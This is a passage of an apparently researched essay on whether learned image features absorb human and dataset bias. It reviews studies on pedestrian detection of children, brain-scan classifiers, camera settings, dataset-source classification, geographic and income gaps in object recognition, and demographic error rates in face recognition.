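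Children were harder to detect than adults for 27 of the 33 detectors, including the 24 best. The average ratio of children's to adults' miss rates varied with the features the detectors used.

| Features or classifier | Number of detectors | Miss rate for children relative to adults |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | 6 | 1.15 times |
| HOG with LBP | 2 | 1.52 times |
| Deep networks | 2 | 1.86 times |

This seems to be only weak evidence that learned features made a gap worse, because there were just two deep networks and the difference in their miss rates for children and adults was not statistically significant. Only about 41 of the 589 marked people (7%) were children. Training data may also have mattered. Detectors trained only on INRIA averaged a ratio of 1.24, while those that also used Caltech, another pedestrian collection, averaged 1.71.

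The best detector missed children almost twice as often as adults, yet it found more children than the next-best detector. A car company that compared detectors only by the ratio of these miss rates could pick one that misses more children. Brandão suggested that the top detectors may have fitted the adult pedestrians in the data too closely, but also pointed out that children are smaller and move in more varied ways.

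*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) later tested eight newer detectors on four other collections. All of them missed significantly more children than adults, with an average difference of 20.14%. Several more years of deep learning had not solved the problem, but the study had no handcrafted detectors for comparison, so its results don't show whether learning the features caused the difference.

### Brain scans and the sex ratio

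If learned features absorb more from their training data, changing the people in that data should affect learned features more than handcrafted ones. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, using brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people.

The handcrafted system used only four numbers: the patient's age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, two areas involved in memory. It combined them by logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives a probability instead of a yes or no:

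P(Alzheimer's) = σ(θ₁ · age + θ₂ · skull volume + θ₃ · hippocampus + θ₄ · entorhinal cortex).

Here σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets the four weights θ. The learned system was a convolutional network that had 337,000 weights and processed the whole three-dimensional scan.

Petersen and colleagues gave both systems 379 scans for training and tuning. They varied the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points and kept the share of people with Alzheimer's constant. They repeated this with different selections of scans, training the logistic regression 125 times and the slower network 50 times. Each test set had 100 other people, half of them women and half of them ill. In a harder test, the systems had to predict which people with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's within five years.

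The share of women in the training set had no significant effect on the logistic regression. Training the network on a larger share of women improved its results for both women and men, though the effects were statistically significant only in the harder test. The researchers therefore did not find that each sex benefits from more training examples of its own sex. They suggested that women may be diagnosed at an earlier stage of the physical disease, which could make their scans more useful for training.

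The logistic regression was also significantly more accurate than the network. This is the clearest case in which a few measurements chosen with medical knowledge beat features learned from the images. But the logistic regression was significantly more accurate for women than for men, and this gap didn't depend on the training set's sex ratio. A model can therefore be unaffected by the balance of its training data and still be unfair, because a fixed set of measurements can suit one group better than another however carefully people balance the examples.

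The two systems also differed in size. The one with handcrafted features had only four weights to learn, while the one with learned features had hundreds of thousands. A system with four weights can learn little from its training set, good or bad. Running a larger network on the same brain volumes would help separate the effect of the features from the effect of size.

The small training sets also put the network at a disadvantage. Petersen and colleagues noted that their sample was typical for this kind of research, but that more scans might change which system performed better. They also reused many of the same people across their 50 runs, so the runs provide less independent evidence than 50 separate groups of patients would.

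Preprocessing also complicates the result. Before either system ran, other programs had aligned the scans or measured parts of the brain, partly using atlases, which are reference maps made from earlier scans. Even a system trained only on men therefore used some information about women. Petersen and colleagues said they might have underestimated the effect of the training set as a result. The "handcrafted" volumes also depended on data from people who were not included in the sex ratio.

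### Did the test photographs favour learned features?

All these comparisons assume that the test images favor neither kind of feature. In *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) argue that this was not true of the contest that handcrafted features lost, because researchers unknowingly tested the older methods on photographs taken with unsuitable camera settings, while the networks had trained on photographs of the same kind.

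The argument began with an earlier experiment by Andreopoulos and Tsotsos, who photographed unchanging scenes under different lighting, with eight shutter speeds and eight levels of gain (how much the camera amplifies its signal). They checked whether five methods for finding distinctive points, including SURF, found the same points as in a reference photograph. Each method worked well only within its own range of settings.

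Tsotsos and colleagues next checked the camera settings used for the photographs in two standard collections, MS COCO and PASCAL VOC 2007. Cameras often store these settings in the image file, and the researchers recovered them for about 59% of MS COCO's training pictures and 31% of PASCAL VOC's. Most exposures were shorter than a tenth of a second, and many were around a sixtieth. Nearly 90% of the MS COCO pictures combined a very short exposure with moderate or low light sensitivity. The researchers found "only a tiny overlap" between the settings in these collections and those that suited the older methods, and concluded that those methods would do terribly on both collections.

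LBP depends on good exposure. When a handcrafted formula works only with certain camera settings, its designer has in effect made an easily overlooked assumption about who will take the pictures and how. A network can adapt to whatever settings are common in its training photographs, so the photographers' habits replace the designer's assumption.

Wu and Tsotsos (2017) had already tried giving each method photographs that suited it in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*. They took 2,240 pictures of five objects under different lighting and camera settings. Two of their four detectors used handcrafted features and two used learned ones, and all four were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007. Wu and Tsotsos compared the camera's automatic exposure with settings chosen for each detector from its earlier results. The scores are mean average precision, with a maximum of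 1.

| Detector | Features | Automatic exposure | Settings chosen for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | HOG | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Bag of words | SIFT and HOG | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| R-CNN | Learned | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| SPP-net | Learned | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Better camera settings helped the handcrafted detectors most. The deformable part model almost caught up with R-CNN, and the two tied at 0.60 in another version of the experiment. With automatic exposure, which aims for a suitable average brightness, the handcrafted detectors had scored lower than they could have. But SPP-net also improved and stayed ahead, so camera settings explain only part of the difference. These figures are rough because the experiment used five objects and one chosen photograph for each object and lighting level.

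The same experiment complicates Tsotsos and colleagues' account. The deformable part model tolerated a wider range of camera settings than the other three detectors, and it clearly did best in the dimmest light. Wu and Tsotsos attributed this to its HOG features, which cope relatively well with changes in lighting. At least one handcrafted feature therefore depended less on camera settings than the learned features it was tested against.

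Tsotsos and colleagues did not run the five point-finding methods on MS COCO or PASCAL VOC, so the claim that they would do terribly is a prediction. Finding the same points in two photographs is also a different task from recognising an object. The researchers acknowledged that differences in cameras, tasks and units made a direct comparison difficult. The decisive 2012 contest used ImageNet, whose camera settings they did not examine.

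Whether the comparison was unfair depends partly on what the systems were for. A robot can adjust its own camera, so testing a method only on badly chosen settings wouldn't show what it could do. But a program that sorts people's holiday photographs has to work with whatever camera settings they used, so failing on ordinary pictures is a real weakness.

Networks trained on ordinary pictures may have the opposite weakness. Tsotsos and colleagues tested four modern detectors, all trained on MS COCO, on pictures grouped by the camera's exposure time and light sensitivity. The detectors were as accurate as usual at common settings, but their scores varied widely at rare ones. Some groups contained few pictures, and the objects differed between groups, so the researchers could not attribute all of the variation to the camera settings.

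## Whether large modern datasets still show how they were collected

Many of the collections in the earlier tests held only thousands of pictures, chosen for one contest or experiment. Researchers have since built collections of millions or even billions of pictures from the web, partly in the hope that size and variety would remove dataset bias. If each of these collections were a fair sample of the same visual world, nothing in a picture would show which one it came from.

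### Naming the source of a web picture

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the 2011 game Name That Dataset with modern collections and networks. The network trained on a million pictures from each of three sources: YFCC, with 100 million photographs from Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned pictures from across the web; and DataComp, with a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It named the right source for 84.7% of new pictures, while random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

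The result also held for other collections. Liu and He added LAION (another collection from Common Crawl), ImageNet and a set of pictures from Wikipedia, then tested all 20 possible combinations of three collections from the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% and passed 80% in 16 of the 20 combinations. Weaker networks also did well on the original three collections. The 2012 design that made deep learning popular reached 77.8%, and a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

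People found it hard to tell which dataset a picture came from. Liu and He recruited 20 machine learning researchers and let them browse labelled training pictures for as long as they liked. The researchers averaged 45.4% accuracy, and only two scored above 50%. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. Some noticed scenery in YFCC and white backgrounds in DataComp, but most pictures lacked such clues.

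A network could do well in training by memorising every picture, so Liu and He tested what happens when memorising is the only option. They split YFCC pictures at random into three sets, which left no real difference between the sets. Without augmentation, a network could memorise 10,000 pictures per set, but training failed with 100,000, and accuracy on new pictures never beat chance. With the real collections, accuracy on new pictures rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training pictures per collection to 84.7% with a million.

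The network might also have relied on faint traces of file compression or colour rounding. Liu and He degraded all the training and test images to disrupt these traces.

| Damage to the pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong random colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Strong noise | 75.1% |
| Reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduced to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4% |

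They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces, but they could not say what else it used.

### Outlines, boxes and captions

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, investigated this by making several versions of the same three collections, each with most of the information removed from the pictures, and training a new classifier on each version. With shorter training than Liu and He had used, a classifier trained on the whole pictures reached 82.0% accuracy.

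| What remained of each picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Object outlines from a segmentation network | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Edges from a handcrafted edge detector | 71.0% |
| Coloured map of objects and surfaces | 69.8% |
| Caption of a paragraph | 66.1% |
| Caption of one sentence | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| New picture generated from the one-sentence caption | 58.1% |
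| List of the ImageNet objects present | 52.0% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

As in 2011, the differences between datasets also showed up in handcrafted features, not only in learned ones. A network trained on pictures of HOG's gradient histograms reached 79.9% accuracy, almost as high as with the photographs themselves, although reaching that accuracy did require a trained network.

Zeng and colleagues found many outdoor scenes and groups of people in YFCC, many single products and graphics on plain backgrounds in DataComp, and a mixture in CC. They attributed these differences to how the collections were built. Flickr's users upload landscapes and personal photographs. DataComp's makers filtered pictures for resemblance to ImageNet's and for a good match with their captions, as rated by the image-text model CLIP. The first filter probably favoured single objects and the second favoured pictures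 containing text. ImageNet thus influenced DataComp through a program, as an older collection had influenced Open Images.

There is separate evidence that how pictures are selected changes what they show. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) tried to rebuild ImageNet by searching LAION's captions for ImageNet's categories. They collected 822,000 pictures without anyone judging whether each was a good example. Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures, although CLIP was about equally accurate on both sets.

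In almost two thirds of the categories, the LAION pictures varied more than ImageNet's. Shirali and Hardt argue that this is because ImageNet's workers looked at each candidate picture and preferred typical examples, whereas a caption search can't select for anything the caption leaves out. A later copy of ImageNet's test set supports this explanation, because the versions of it that used pictures fewer workers had approved looked more like the LAION set.

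### Traces of the original size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that most of the signal in Name That Dataset is unrelated to what the images show. Networks usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software enlarges smaller originals, which blurs them, and shrinks larger ones. The datasets differ in their original image sizes. Images about 100 pixels across are most common in DataComp, for example, while those about 640 pixels across are more common in CC. A network that detects the effects of resizing could often guess the dataset without recognising anything in the image, which might explain how a network with 7,000 weights did better at the task than 20 researchers.

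Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Fake or JPEG?* that information about a picture's original size survives resizing, although Liu and He assumed that resizing stopped the network from using size directly. Grommelt's group studied programs that tell photographs from AI-generated pictures. Each program had learned from generated pictures of a single size. For three of the four sizes examined, the program was more likely to mistake a real photograph for a generated one if the photograph was originally about that size, even though every picture had been resized to 224 pixels in the same way.

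Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three kinds of network, all pretrained on ImageNet, to identify which dataset a picture came from, using 10,000 pictures each from YFCC, CC and DataComp. The networks were right 84% to 87% of the time, about the same as Liu and He's. The researchers then gave them computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, each network assigned 746 to 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 made at 640 by 640 pixels, each assigned 493 to 571 to CC.

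This shows that a picture's size can affect the network's answer when the picture contains no other clue, although the network still assigned about half of the textures at the larger size to the other two collections. It doesn't show how much a network relies on size when the picture has ordinary content, such as a dog on a beach.

In a second test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, to cover up the traces of the first resizing. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9% for one network, and to 68.4% and 71.6% for the other two. The researchers acknowledge that some traces remained, but the extra step also threw away three quarters of the pixels, and with them fine detail that belongs to the content. The fall of about 13 points could therefore overstate or understate the role of size. Even so, 70.9% is more than twice the score for guessing.

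Liu and He's test at 64 by 64 pixels destroyed even more detail, yet their network was still 78.4% accurate. They used a hundred times as many training pictures, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks tell datasets apart mainly by the effects of enlarging small pictures.

In one test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted the original picture. Networks trained only on these differences identified which dataset a picture came from with 88.5% to 89.4% accuracy, higher than networks trained on whole pictures. The researchers take this as evidence that resizing alone leaves traces that identify each dataset.

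But the residue also shows the outlines of objects, because shrinking a picture loses mostly fine detail, much of it along their edges. The procedure also exaggerates differences in size. An original of 100 by 100 pixels loses very little when it is enlarged and then shrunk again, so its residue should be almost blank, while a picture 1,000 pixels across loses a great deal. The high score confirms that original size is informative, but a network in ordinary use never receives such a clear record of it.

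The two groups also disagree about why more training pictures help. Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest that a larger sample gives the network a better estimate of each collection's mix of image sizes. Their own plots are evidence against this, because 2,000 pictures already reproduced CC's mix almost exactly, while accuracy in Liu and He's experiments was still rising well beyond 10,000. But a network might need many examples to learn to detect faint traces of resizing.

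### What grouping by similarity can miss

Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed sorting pictures by similarity instead of training on source labels. They encoded each picture with DINOv2 and reduced each encoding to 20 numbers. A standard clustering program then divided the pictures into three groups without using their source labels. Matching the groups to the collections in the most favourable way gave an accuracy of 47.0%. The same method scored 81.8% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories such as cats and ships. Larger versions of DINOv2 raised the CIFAR-10 score to 96.4% but did not improve the score for the web collections.

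They conclude that the three collections overlap heavily in content. But a grouping program finds the largest differences between pictures, which may not be the ones that separate the collections. Suppose two collections each contain mugs and cars, and everything faces right in the first and left in the second. A program set to form two groups would probably put the mugs in one and the cars in the other. It would score 50% at naming the source, no better than chance, even though the direction each object faces shows which collection it came from.

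A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features, with source labels, reached 66.9% accuracy. The features contained much more information about the source than the grouping had used, but some of it may have been about image size. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested for this by enlarging DataComp pictures with a program that adds plausible detail without changing the subject. A linear classifier distinguished the originals from the enlarged copies with 76.6% accuracy, while grouping reached 50.0%, the level of chance.

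Saleknia and Sabokrou see this as a reason to trust grouping, since it ignored a superficial difference. But this also shows that grouping can completely miss a difference that the features contain, so it could also miss a subtle difference in content.

They accept that the collections still differ somewhat in content. Among the pictures that the program grouped correctly, those from CC mostly showed people, clothes and interiors, those from DataComp looked like product photographs, and those from YFCC were mainly outdoor scenes. These themes are close to the ones Zeng and colleagues found. About 85% of the correctly grouped pictures in each collection fitted its theme, but they were picked out because they were easy to place, so the share in the whole collection may be much lower.

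### Which reading fits the evidence

Captions are the best evidence for differences in content because they contain no pixels. Image size could affect a caption only indirectly, for instance if the captioning program described a blurry thumbnail more vaguely. When a single program generated new pictures from the captions, without using the original files, a network still identified the source dataset 58.1% of the time. A one-sentence description of an image's content therefore seems to be enough for roughly 60% accuracy.

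Outlines are weaker evidence than they seem, because Zeng and colleagues drew them before the final resizing. They first reduced any picture whose shorter side was over 500 pixels, but left smaller ones alone. At test time, they resized every drawing to 256 pixels on its shorter side. A line one pixel wide would shrink to about half a pixel on a 500-pixel picture but grow to about two and a half pixels on a 100-pixel one. A network could use line thickness to infer the original size. The depth maps and HOG pictures were also made before the final resizing, so they could contain similar clues.

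The same objection applies to another of their controls. They passed each picture through a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and accuracy fell only to 77.4%, which they took as a sign that low-level traces matter less than content. But a thumbnail would still have a low resolution after being rebuilt, so enlarging it would still make it blurry.

The evidence so far suggests that classifiers use both the content of images and traces in the files. A classifier given only content scores well above chance. The remaining 20 points or so probably come partly from size, and partly from content that captions leave out and other traces in the files. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) reports that encoders also retain information about compression and camera model. Saleknia and Sabokrou compare the problem to a game of whac-a-mole, because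 when one superficial clue is removed, a network can use another.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training and testing a network only on pictures that match across the collections in original width, height and compression. If accuracy stayed near 84%, size would not be needed to explain it. If it dropped to about 50%, Saleknia and Sabokrou would be largely right. The test would have to cover several sizes, because small pictures may show different things from large ones.

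A companion experiment would hold the content constant by dividing large pictures from one collection into three random groups and shrinking each group to match the mix of sizes in YFCC, CC or DataComp. Any success at telling the groups apart would then come from size. Neither side appears to have run these experiments, and there seems to have been no published reply to Saleknia and Sabokrou by early December 2026.

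On either explanation, large collections still show how people gathered them. A picture's size depends on where someone found it and how that website processes uploads, and its subject depends on who uses the site. The two explanations call for different remedies, because careful preprocessing could remove most traces of size but can't add street scenes to a collection of product photographs.

### When a recognisable source does harm

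Recognising a picture's source can mislead a model when the source predicts the answer in training but not in use. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three robot-control models trained on a mixture of smaller collections, each recorded in its own setting. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appeared only in a different part of the training data.

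Xing and colleagues worked out how strongly an irrelevant detail, such as the camera's viewpoint, can give away the task. They considered an equal mixture of two collections that share no viewpoints and no tasks, and in which viewpoint and task are unrelated within each collection. The link between the two in the mixture is then

link = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks in both collections, measured in bits. A link of 1 means that the viewpoint reveals the task completely, and 0 means that it reveals nothing. If each collection has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, each of the four terms is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to one third. Sharing viewpoints or tasks between the collections weakens it further. Xing and colleagues found that web image collections overlap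 far more than the robot collections did, so this kind of failure should be less severe there.

Detectors of AI-generated pictures can lose accuracy by relying on clues to how their training pictures were collected. Grommelt and colleagues retrained detectors on photographs and generated pictures that matched in size, compression and category. Average accuracy across eight picture generators, most of which a given detector had not trained on, rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though matching cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000.

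Medical images carry the same risk. If one hospital supplied most of the scans with tumours and another most of the healthy ones, a network could diagnose by recognising the hospital. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) therefore uses dataset classification to test whether an encoder separates mammograms by collection.

A collection can also do harm by leaving things out. Liu and He trained networks without labels on each of their six collections and measured the error on all six. On every collection, the network trained on it had the lowest error. On DataComp, for example, the network trained on YFCC had an error of 2.67, compared with 1.77 for the one trained on DataComp. An equal mixture of all six collections, with no more pictures in total, gave the lowest average error. The task was to match altered copies of the same picture, so these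 errors don't translate directly into mistakes about cars or people.

A high score at Name That Dataset does not imply that a dataset is unfair to groups of people. Liu and He point out that a dataset of indoor furniture would be nearly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world, and a network would easily recognise it.

A low score on dataset classification does not prove that a dataset is fair or balanced, because the test detects only differences between collections. Liu and He's network often confused DataComp with LAION, probably because both were drawn from Common Crawl and filtered with CLIP to keep pictures that matched their captions. Anything this shared source and filter leave out would be missing from both collections, and the test would not reveal it.

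## Which people and places the training images show

The best-known image collections contain relatively few images of life outside North America and Europe, including kitchens, weddings and faces. Comparing collections with one another can't reveal what all of them leave out. If human bias moved into the data when learned features replaced handcrafted ones, learned systems should make more mistakes on images of the people and places that these collections underrepresent.

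### From missing pictures to mistakes

Training adjusts each weight by an average over many pictures, so a cue that helps with only a few of them has little influence. Suppose a network learns to recognise soap from 1,000 pictures, 980 of pump bottles and 20 of plain bars. A pump detector has a gradient of size 0.2 on each bottle picture and zero on each bar picture, and a bar detector has the reverse. The average gradient is 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 for the pump detector and 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 for the bar detector, so the pump detector starts to form 49 times as fast.

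With enough training the network might still learn to detect bars of soap, but similar-looking objects in other categories can interfere. If a pale block is soap in 20 pictures and cheese in 200, treating pale blocks as soap raises the total error, so training suppresses that response unless the network finds something else, such as a washbasin, that separates the two. If the collection has no bars of soap, training does nothing to make the network recognise them.

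A lower average error can hide worse performance on some kinds of pictures. In this invented example, a newer model makes fewer mistakes overall but more on pictures from poorer homes.

| Homes | Test pictures | Mistakes by older model | Mistakes by newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 950 | 38 (4%) | 19 (2%) |
| Poorer | 50 | 20 (40%) | 25 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 58 (5.8%) | 44 (4.4%) |

A developer who looked only at the last row would choose the newer model.

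### Where the photographs come from

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues traced the countries of origin of photographs in ImageNet and Open Images. They could locate about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and a smaller share of ImageNet's. About 32% of the located Open Images pictures came from the United States, 2% from India and 1% from China. In ImageNet, about 45% of the located pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. The pictures they couldn't locate may be distributed differently, but the difference would have to be very large for either dataset to match the world's population.

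The researchers also asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures online of bridegrooms from their own communities. A network trained on ImageNet often labelled these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour. When the researchers mapped which pixels had most influenced the label, the maps they examined highlighted the man's face rather than his clothes. The errors may therefore have a cause other than the obvious one, a shortage of Indian wedding clothing in the training images. The test does not show exactly which missing examples caused them.

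Newer and much larger collections are also uneven. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied English captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, from Re-LAION (a revised version of LAION), DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They used a language model to identify the country from any place named in the caption. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could assign to a country, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

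These figures cover only captions that name a place, and people photographing their own house may see no reason to name the country. The figures also depend heavily on language. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so some of the missing pictures are on the web but are left out of collections limited to English captions. Adding pictures of a country doesn't guarantee variety, however. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate link between the number of pictures from a country and how much those pictures differed.

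### Soap in Nepal

Researchers need test pictures from many kinds of home to find out whether uneven collections go with uneven accuracy, and Dollar Street provides them. Photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries, took pictures of everyday objects, and recorded each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested five commercial systems and one trained on public data. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five guesses matched the object. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes with incomes over $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for objects photographed in the United States than for those photographed in Somalia or Burkina Faso. For a picture of soap from a home in Nepal, all six systems included food among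 their guesses, and one guessed cheese and bread.

The researchers suggested two causes: the training data had too few pictures from poorer countries, and the pictures were typically collected with English search terms. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi finds different scenes from searching in English. The researchers didn't retrain the systems on other pictures, so these causes are plausible but not demonstrated.

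Some of the gap may come from the test's labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so a picture labelled "refrigerator" can show pots a family uses to keep things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed", and adds descriptions such as "object used for sleeping" to the collection. A system that answers "straw mat" has recognised the object correctly, but its answer would be scored as a mistake under the original label.

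Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, looked for visual causes. For about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures, people noted how each one differed from three typical pictures of the same object, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, colour and texture. The researchers then calculated how much more common each factor was among a model's mistakes:

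error ratio = (share of mistakes with the factor − share of all pictures with it) / share of all pictures with it.

If an unusual texture appears in 5% of all pictures but 15% of the mistakes, the ratio is 2, because the 10-point difference is twice 5%. Texture, darker lighting and partly hidden objects were most closely linked to the gap in accuracy between income groups. People marked texture as distinctive in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. For CLIP, an image-text model, accuracy fell by 25.7% from the high-income group to the low-income group.

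Darker lighting is partly a matter of photography, since pictures taken in a home with few lamps are darker whatever objects they show. Pixels per inch, by contrast, had almost no relation to accuracy. Gustafson and colleagues also found only a weak relation between accuracy and the number of ImageNet pictures in each category. They concluded that imbalance between categories in training explained very little, but this doesn't rule out geography as a cause. A network could train on thousands of pictures of roofs and still fail to recognize thatched ones if nearly all the roofs in training were tiled.

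The "typical" pictures were the ones that a ResNet classified correctly with the most confidence. The factors therefore describe how a picture differs from those that one network classified best, which a person might not call typical. Still, a model trained to rely less on texture was 4.1% more accurate on low-income pictures with distinctive textures, which suggests that texture caused some of the mistakes.

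### Did better models close the gap?

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a collection of household objects that people in six world regions photographed for the dataset. They measured the gap in accuracy between Europe, where it was usually highest, and Africa, where it was usually lowest. On Dollar Street, the gap averaged 14.5 percentage points for ResNets and was 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5.

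Between the weakest and best models tested, the Dollar Street gap more than tripled. The tripling overstates the problem, because a model that recognises very little can't have a large gap in points. Accuracy rose for both regions, but almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. The newer model would therefore still have worked better for someone in Africa, but it would have left them further behind people in Europe. On GeoDE, accuracy in the two regions improved at much more similar rates, and progress on ImageNet did not predict whether the gap would shrink.

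More data has helped in some tests. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained image-text models on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion different pictures from the web. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so training on the smaller collections repeated each picture many times. The table gives the results for the largest model. Gaps are in percentage points and are measured between regions for GeoDE and between income groups for Dollar Street.

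| Different pictures | GeoDE error | GeoDE gap | Dollar Street error | Dollar Street gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 3.6 | 50.0% | 32.2 |
| 10 billion | 4.9% | 3.0 | 48.6% | 33.0 |
| 100 billion | 4.8% | 2.7 | 47.4% | 32.1 |

The results on GeoDE are the best evidence here that learning removes bias. Regions differed by less than three points, although the model was wrong about fewer than one picture in 20, which left little room for a gap. The income gap on Dollar Street barely changed. Wang and colleagues wrote that using 100 billion pictures reduces such disparities, but their Dollar Street figures support this only for the smallest of their three models, whose gap fell from 32.5 to 29.0. The middle model's gap rose slightly, from 29.7 to 30.4.

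*STAMP* (2026), a paper on predicting how well models will do on unfamiliar images, also suggests that better models are not closing the income gap. The models its method rated highest were more accurate for every income group on Dollar Street, but they gained most on pictures from richer homes.

Vision-language models have a similar problem when they guess where a photograph was taken. In *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025), four such models named the right city for 56.5% of street views from a mainly Western group of countries and 37.4% of those from Africa. The gap was 26.8 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 9.7 for Gemini, so it depends heavily on the model. These results only measure how well models recognise places, and a model that fails to name a city could still correctly identify everything in the street.

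### Were the features missing?

An experiment by Richards and colleagues bears on the idea that models never form features for rare groups. They kept the features of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer fixed and used Dollar Street pictures to retrain only the last layer, which turns features into categories.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Europe–Africa gap before | Europe–Africa gap after |
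|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% | 4.9 | 1.6 |

Changing the last layer could not have helped this much unless the network had already formed features that could distinguish objects in African homes. Much of the useful information was already there, but the old last layer used it poorly. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest this. With more pictures, their largest model's error in identifying where a Dollar Street picture was taken fell from 64.6% to 53.7%, even though the income gap in naming objects remained.

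The improvement on Dollar Street came partly from learning to follow that collection's labels, including those that name objects by their use. But the gap also shrank on GeoDE, which the researchers hadn't used for retraining. Because a gap of 5.5 points remained, the experiment doesn't show that every useful feature was present. It suggests that an unbalanced collection can distort the final classifier more than it distorts the features the classifier uses. Handcrafted systems also had trained classifiers, so unbalanced collections could distort them in the same way.

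### Two ways to get a face wrong

For people, the best-known test is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female on portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, as would separate figures for skin colour and gender.

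The companies kept their training images private, so the test could measure the gap but not show whether the training sample caused it. The groups in such tests are also approximate. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that race and gender labels in image collections usually record how an annotator saw someone, not how that person would describe themselves.

Classifying a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. A face matcher gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score passes a threshold. It can make a false match, by accepting photographs of two different people, or a false non-match, by rejecting two photographs of the same person. A false match might let a stranger unlock a phone or lead the police to the wrong person, while a false non-match might keep someone out of their own account.

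Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka measured false match and false non-match rates for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2019, testing 189 mostly commercial algorithms. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With a 100-fold difference, a million comparisons in each group could produce 10 false matches in one group and 1,000 in the other.

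The two results support different sides of the dispute. The most accurate algorithms rarely failed to match two photographs of the same person, so the differences between groups in that kind of error had to be small. Better systems did shrink that gap. But the gaps in false matches remained large for many algorithms.

The errors also depended on where developers worked. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues reviewed this research in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020) and found that algorithms from Asia recognised Asian faces more easily, while those from Europe did better with white faces. They attributed this to the country of development and presumably the training data, rather than to any group being inherently harder to recognise. Faces are the same wherever an algorithm is developed, so this pattern counts against the explanation that Klare and colleagues gave for their police photographs.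 The results for women are harder to explain this way, since most studies found more errors of both kinds for them.

### What a threshold can and cannot explain

Drozdowski and colleagues distinguish between group differences in a matcher's scores and in the decisions based on them. A single threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in false matches, because developers usually set it so high that only the most similar pairs pass. If pairs of different people from one group tend to score slightly higher, many more of those pairs may pass. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for everyone but increases false non-matches.

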